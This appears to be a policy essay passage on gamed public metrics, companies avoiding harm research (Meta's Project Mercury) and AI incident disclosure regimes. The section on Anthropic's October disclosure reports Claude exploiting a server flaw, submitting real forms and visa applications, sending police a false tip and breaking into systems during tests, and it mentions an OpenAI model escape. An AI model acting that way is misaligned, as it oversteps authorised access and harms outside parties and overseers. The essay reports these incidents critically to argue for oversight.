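There were probably real gains too. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming, and auditors found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. In March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost nobody had been waiting over a year for a planned admission. In Scotland 10% of waiting patients had waited that long, in Wales 16% and in Northern Ireland 22%, and none of these countries had star ratings. *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study from REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, points out that the four health services were otherwise very similar, which makes the comparison useful. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins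 as saying that waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily".

Surveys of patients suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than the official figures showed. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the size of that error is unlikely to have changed much in two years, so the eight-point rise is good evidence that care got faster.

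Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. The English case also can't show the effect of publication alone, because the government started publishing ratings and threatening managers' jobs at about the same time.

### When operators stop measuring

A technology company usually decides for itself whether to study the harm its products do, whereas a hospital can hardly stop recording its patients' arrival times.

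In a court filing that became public in November 2025, US school districts suing Meta described a 2020 study code-named Project Mercury. Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to study what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the results, and internally blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the company had worked hard to make its products safer.

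Meta's objection is plausible because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But a flaw in a worrying study is normally a reason to run a better one, and researchers could have tested for this flaw by asking participants beforehand what they expected.

Other allegations link the loss of research more directly to publicity. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that after Frances Haugen leaked internal documents in 2021, Meta's lawyers began screening, and sometimes vetoing, research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. That number doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't show how many studies the lawyers blocked or narrowed.

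Juries have since found against Meta in two related cases. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that in March 2026 one jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about data privacy and hate speech (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) reports that Meta was ordered to pay $25 billion in the New Mexico case. Neither verdict settles why Meta ended Project Mercury, and the school districts are pursuing their claims in separate federal litigation.

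A $25 billion penalty gives a company a strong reason not to lie about harms. Unfortunately, it can also discourage the company from looking for them, because a company can't wilfully lie about a harm it doesn't know about. That defence isn't available to a company that ran a study and hid the result.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

AI companies face the same choice about incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described several actions Claude had taken without authorisation. It had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their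 systems.

Some of the details came out anyway. Philadelphia's police announced that Claude had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told them about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A State Department official said one of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed.

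The White House reacted on the day Anthropic published. Its AI task force said all AI companies must report and fix such incidents but specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) attributes the new requirement to Anthropic's incidents.

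On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents about security incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. There is no evidence that Anthropic's disclosure led to these demands, and the FTC had confirmed its investigation by 5 October, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

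Another company that watched all this would probably decide whether to disclose its next incident by weighing the cost of disclosure against the risk of getting caught hiding it. Suppose disclosure would cost $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and getting caught would cost $50 million. Disclosure is then cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. That chance may be high if a model has sent forms to a government department, but it is much lower if the incident stayed inside the company's own computers. Hostile reactions are therefore most likely to deter disclosure of the incidents that outsiders have no other way to discover.

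There is also some evidence that one company's disclosure encourages others to disclose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that OpenAI's account of its models' escape in July prompted the investigation that led Anthropic to report three incidents of its own. The FTC's investigation was already public by October, and it did not stop Anthropic from publishing its account that month. Still, Anthropic promotes itself as a careful company, and others may respond differently. The White House requirement should help a little, because a company that reports an incident will look less unusual if its rivals have to report theirs. Without penalties, the requirement will mostly affect companies already inclined to comply.

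### A duty to measure, and random audits

A duty to report incidents is of limited use if a company can avoid it by not looking for incidents. Regulators should name some harms that every large operator has to measure at set intervals. A social media company, for example, could be required to run an experiment like Project Mercury every year, with outside researchers helping to design it. The regulator would have to set a minimum sample size.

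Even a company that wants to find its incidents can miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some relevant records, which staff noticed only while assembling files for METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

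The request from METR helped because somebody had to put together a complete set of records for an outsider. Random audits have a similar benefit, and they are very good at detecting common problems. If a service has altered 5% of its records, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered record. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 NHS trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

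Random audits are poor at finding rare events. A random sample of a million records from Anthropic's 481 million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four break-ins. For incidents this rare, an auditor should check how the company searches its records and whether it has left any out.

### Measures that operators can't predict

Bevan and Hood suggest making it harder for organisations to know which figures will count. The public would know the procedure in advance and see all the details afterwards, but the organisations would not know the details at the time. Speed cameras work this way when drivers know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

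This may seem to conflict with the rule that operators should fix their definitions before measuring anything. The two are compatible if the regulator publishes a long list of exact definitions and draws from it by lottery at the end of the year. Suppose the list has 20 measures and the regulator draws five. A company that neglected eight of them to concentrate on the rest would have only a 5% chance that none of the eight came up:

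(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 0.051.

The company would have no reason to call this unfair, because it knew all 20 definitions from the start. The main disadvantage is the cost of keeping records for measures the regulator may never draw. The lottery also breaks the yearly series that readers need to follow a trend, so the regulator should also publish a few core measures every year.

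### Retiring a worn-out metric

A measure may need replacing when nearly everyone gets a top score, when results bunch at the target, or when it stops predicting the outcome people care about. In 2017, England replaced its ambulance targets with new ones that include the average response time and the time within which services reach 90% of patients. With an average, a minute saved counts the same on every call, so services get no extra credit for bringing a time just under eight minutes.

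Operators shouldn't decide when to retire a public metric, because they will be most eager to drop one that makes them look bad. Ambulance services have consistently missed the new response-time targets since early 2021, according to Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*. Patients still need to know how long an ambulance will take, even though a service might well call such a target unrealistic.

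### Whistleblowers

Often only insiders know that a company cancelled a study. California's SB 53 protects some of them. It covers staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and forbids frontier developers from punishing them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell whoever made a report what they are doing about it.

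The law protects only people who report catastrophic risks, which it defines narrowly. It probably would not protect someone at an AI company who reported that managers had cancelled research on sycophancy. A better law would also protect people who tell a regulator that a company has stopped measuring a known harm or has changed a result.

If the allegations about Meta's lawyers are true, a leak can also make a company more reluctant to do research. This is another reason to combine whistleblower protection with a duty to measure, so that a company can't respond to a leak by stopping the research.

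### Confidential reporting

Other industries have tried to get more information by promising to keep some of it confidential:

| US system | What stays confidential | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The names of the people who report | Many of the reports, without names |
| Patient-safety organisations | What hospitals tell them about errors, and the analysis | National summaries |
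| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Each plant's rating and the report behind it | None of this, though the regulator publishes its own indicators |

The aviation regulator started its own reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff can phone a pilot for details before removing the pilot's name from the report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

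Evidence that such promises work comes from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 to make reports by air traffic controllers confidential and free from punishment. According to a 2003 paper by Peter Nørbjerg, the number of reports rose from 15 in the year before the law to 980 in the year after. Incidents can't have become 65 times as common in a year, so controllers must have been reporting much more of what they saw. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from confidentiality.

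The evidence from medicine is weaker. A 2005 US law lets hospitals share information about errors with patient-safety organisations, and generally keeps that information out of court. In 2012, government inspectors found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. This was partly because staff didn't recognise the events as harm they should report, which legal protection can't solve.

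Nuclear companies founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit each plant and give it a rating from 1 to 5, which the plant's insurer can use to set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes indicators for the same plants, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, and colours each one green, white, yellow or red. Nearly all of them are green, so readers can learn little from them about which plants are better run. INPO's ratings are probably more informative, but people who live near a plant can't see them.

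INPO has shared its reports with the regulator voluntarily, on condition that they stay confidential. When campaigners sued to see them, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if it became public. That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that inspectors would learn less if the ratings were public.

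The public loses something different in each case. Air passengers can read about mistakes but can't use the reports to compare airlines, or to calculate how often a mistake happens, because reporting is voluntary. An injured patient may lose evidence for a lawsuit. People near a nuclear plant don't learn what its insurer knows.

Confidential reporting is best used to supplement public figures. Florida's supreme court ruled in 2017 that a hospital couldn't use a federal confidentiality law to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. AI regulators could make a similar distinction by requiring companies to disclose actual harm publicly and letting their staff report near misses in confidence to a body that can't punish them.

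Anonymizing reports would be harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have had the same near miss over the same airport, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of a model's escape could identify the company and perhaps the team. The body that received the reports could give the details to safety staff at every frontier developer straight away and publish a fuller account a year later.
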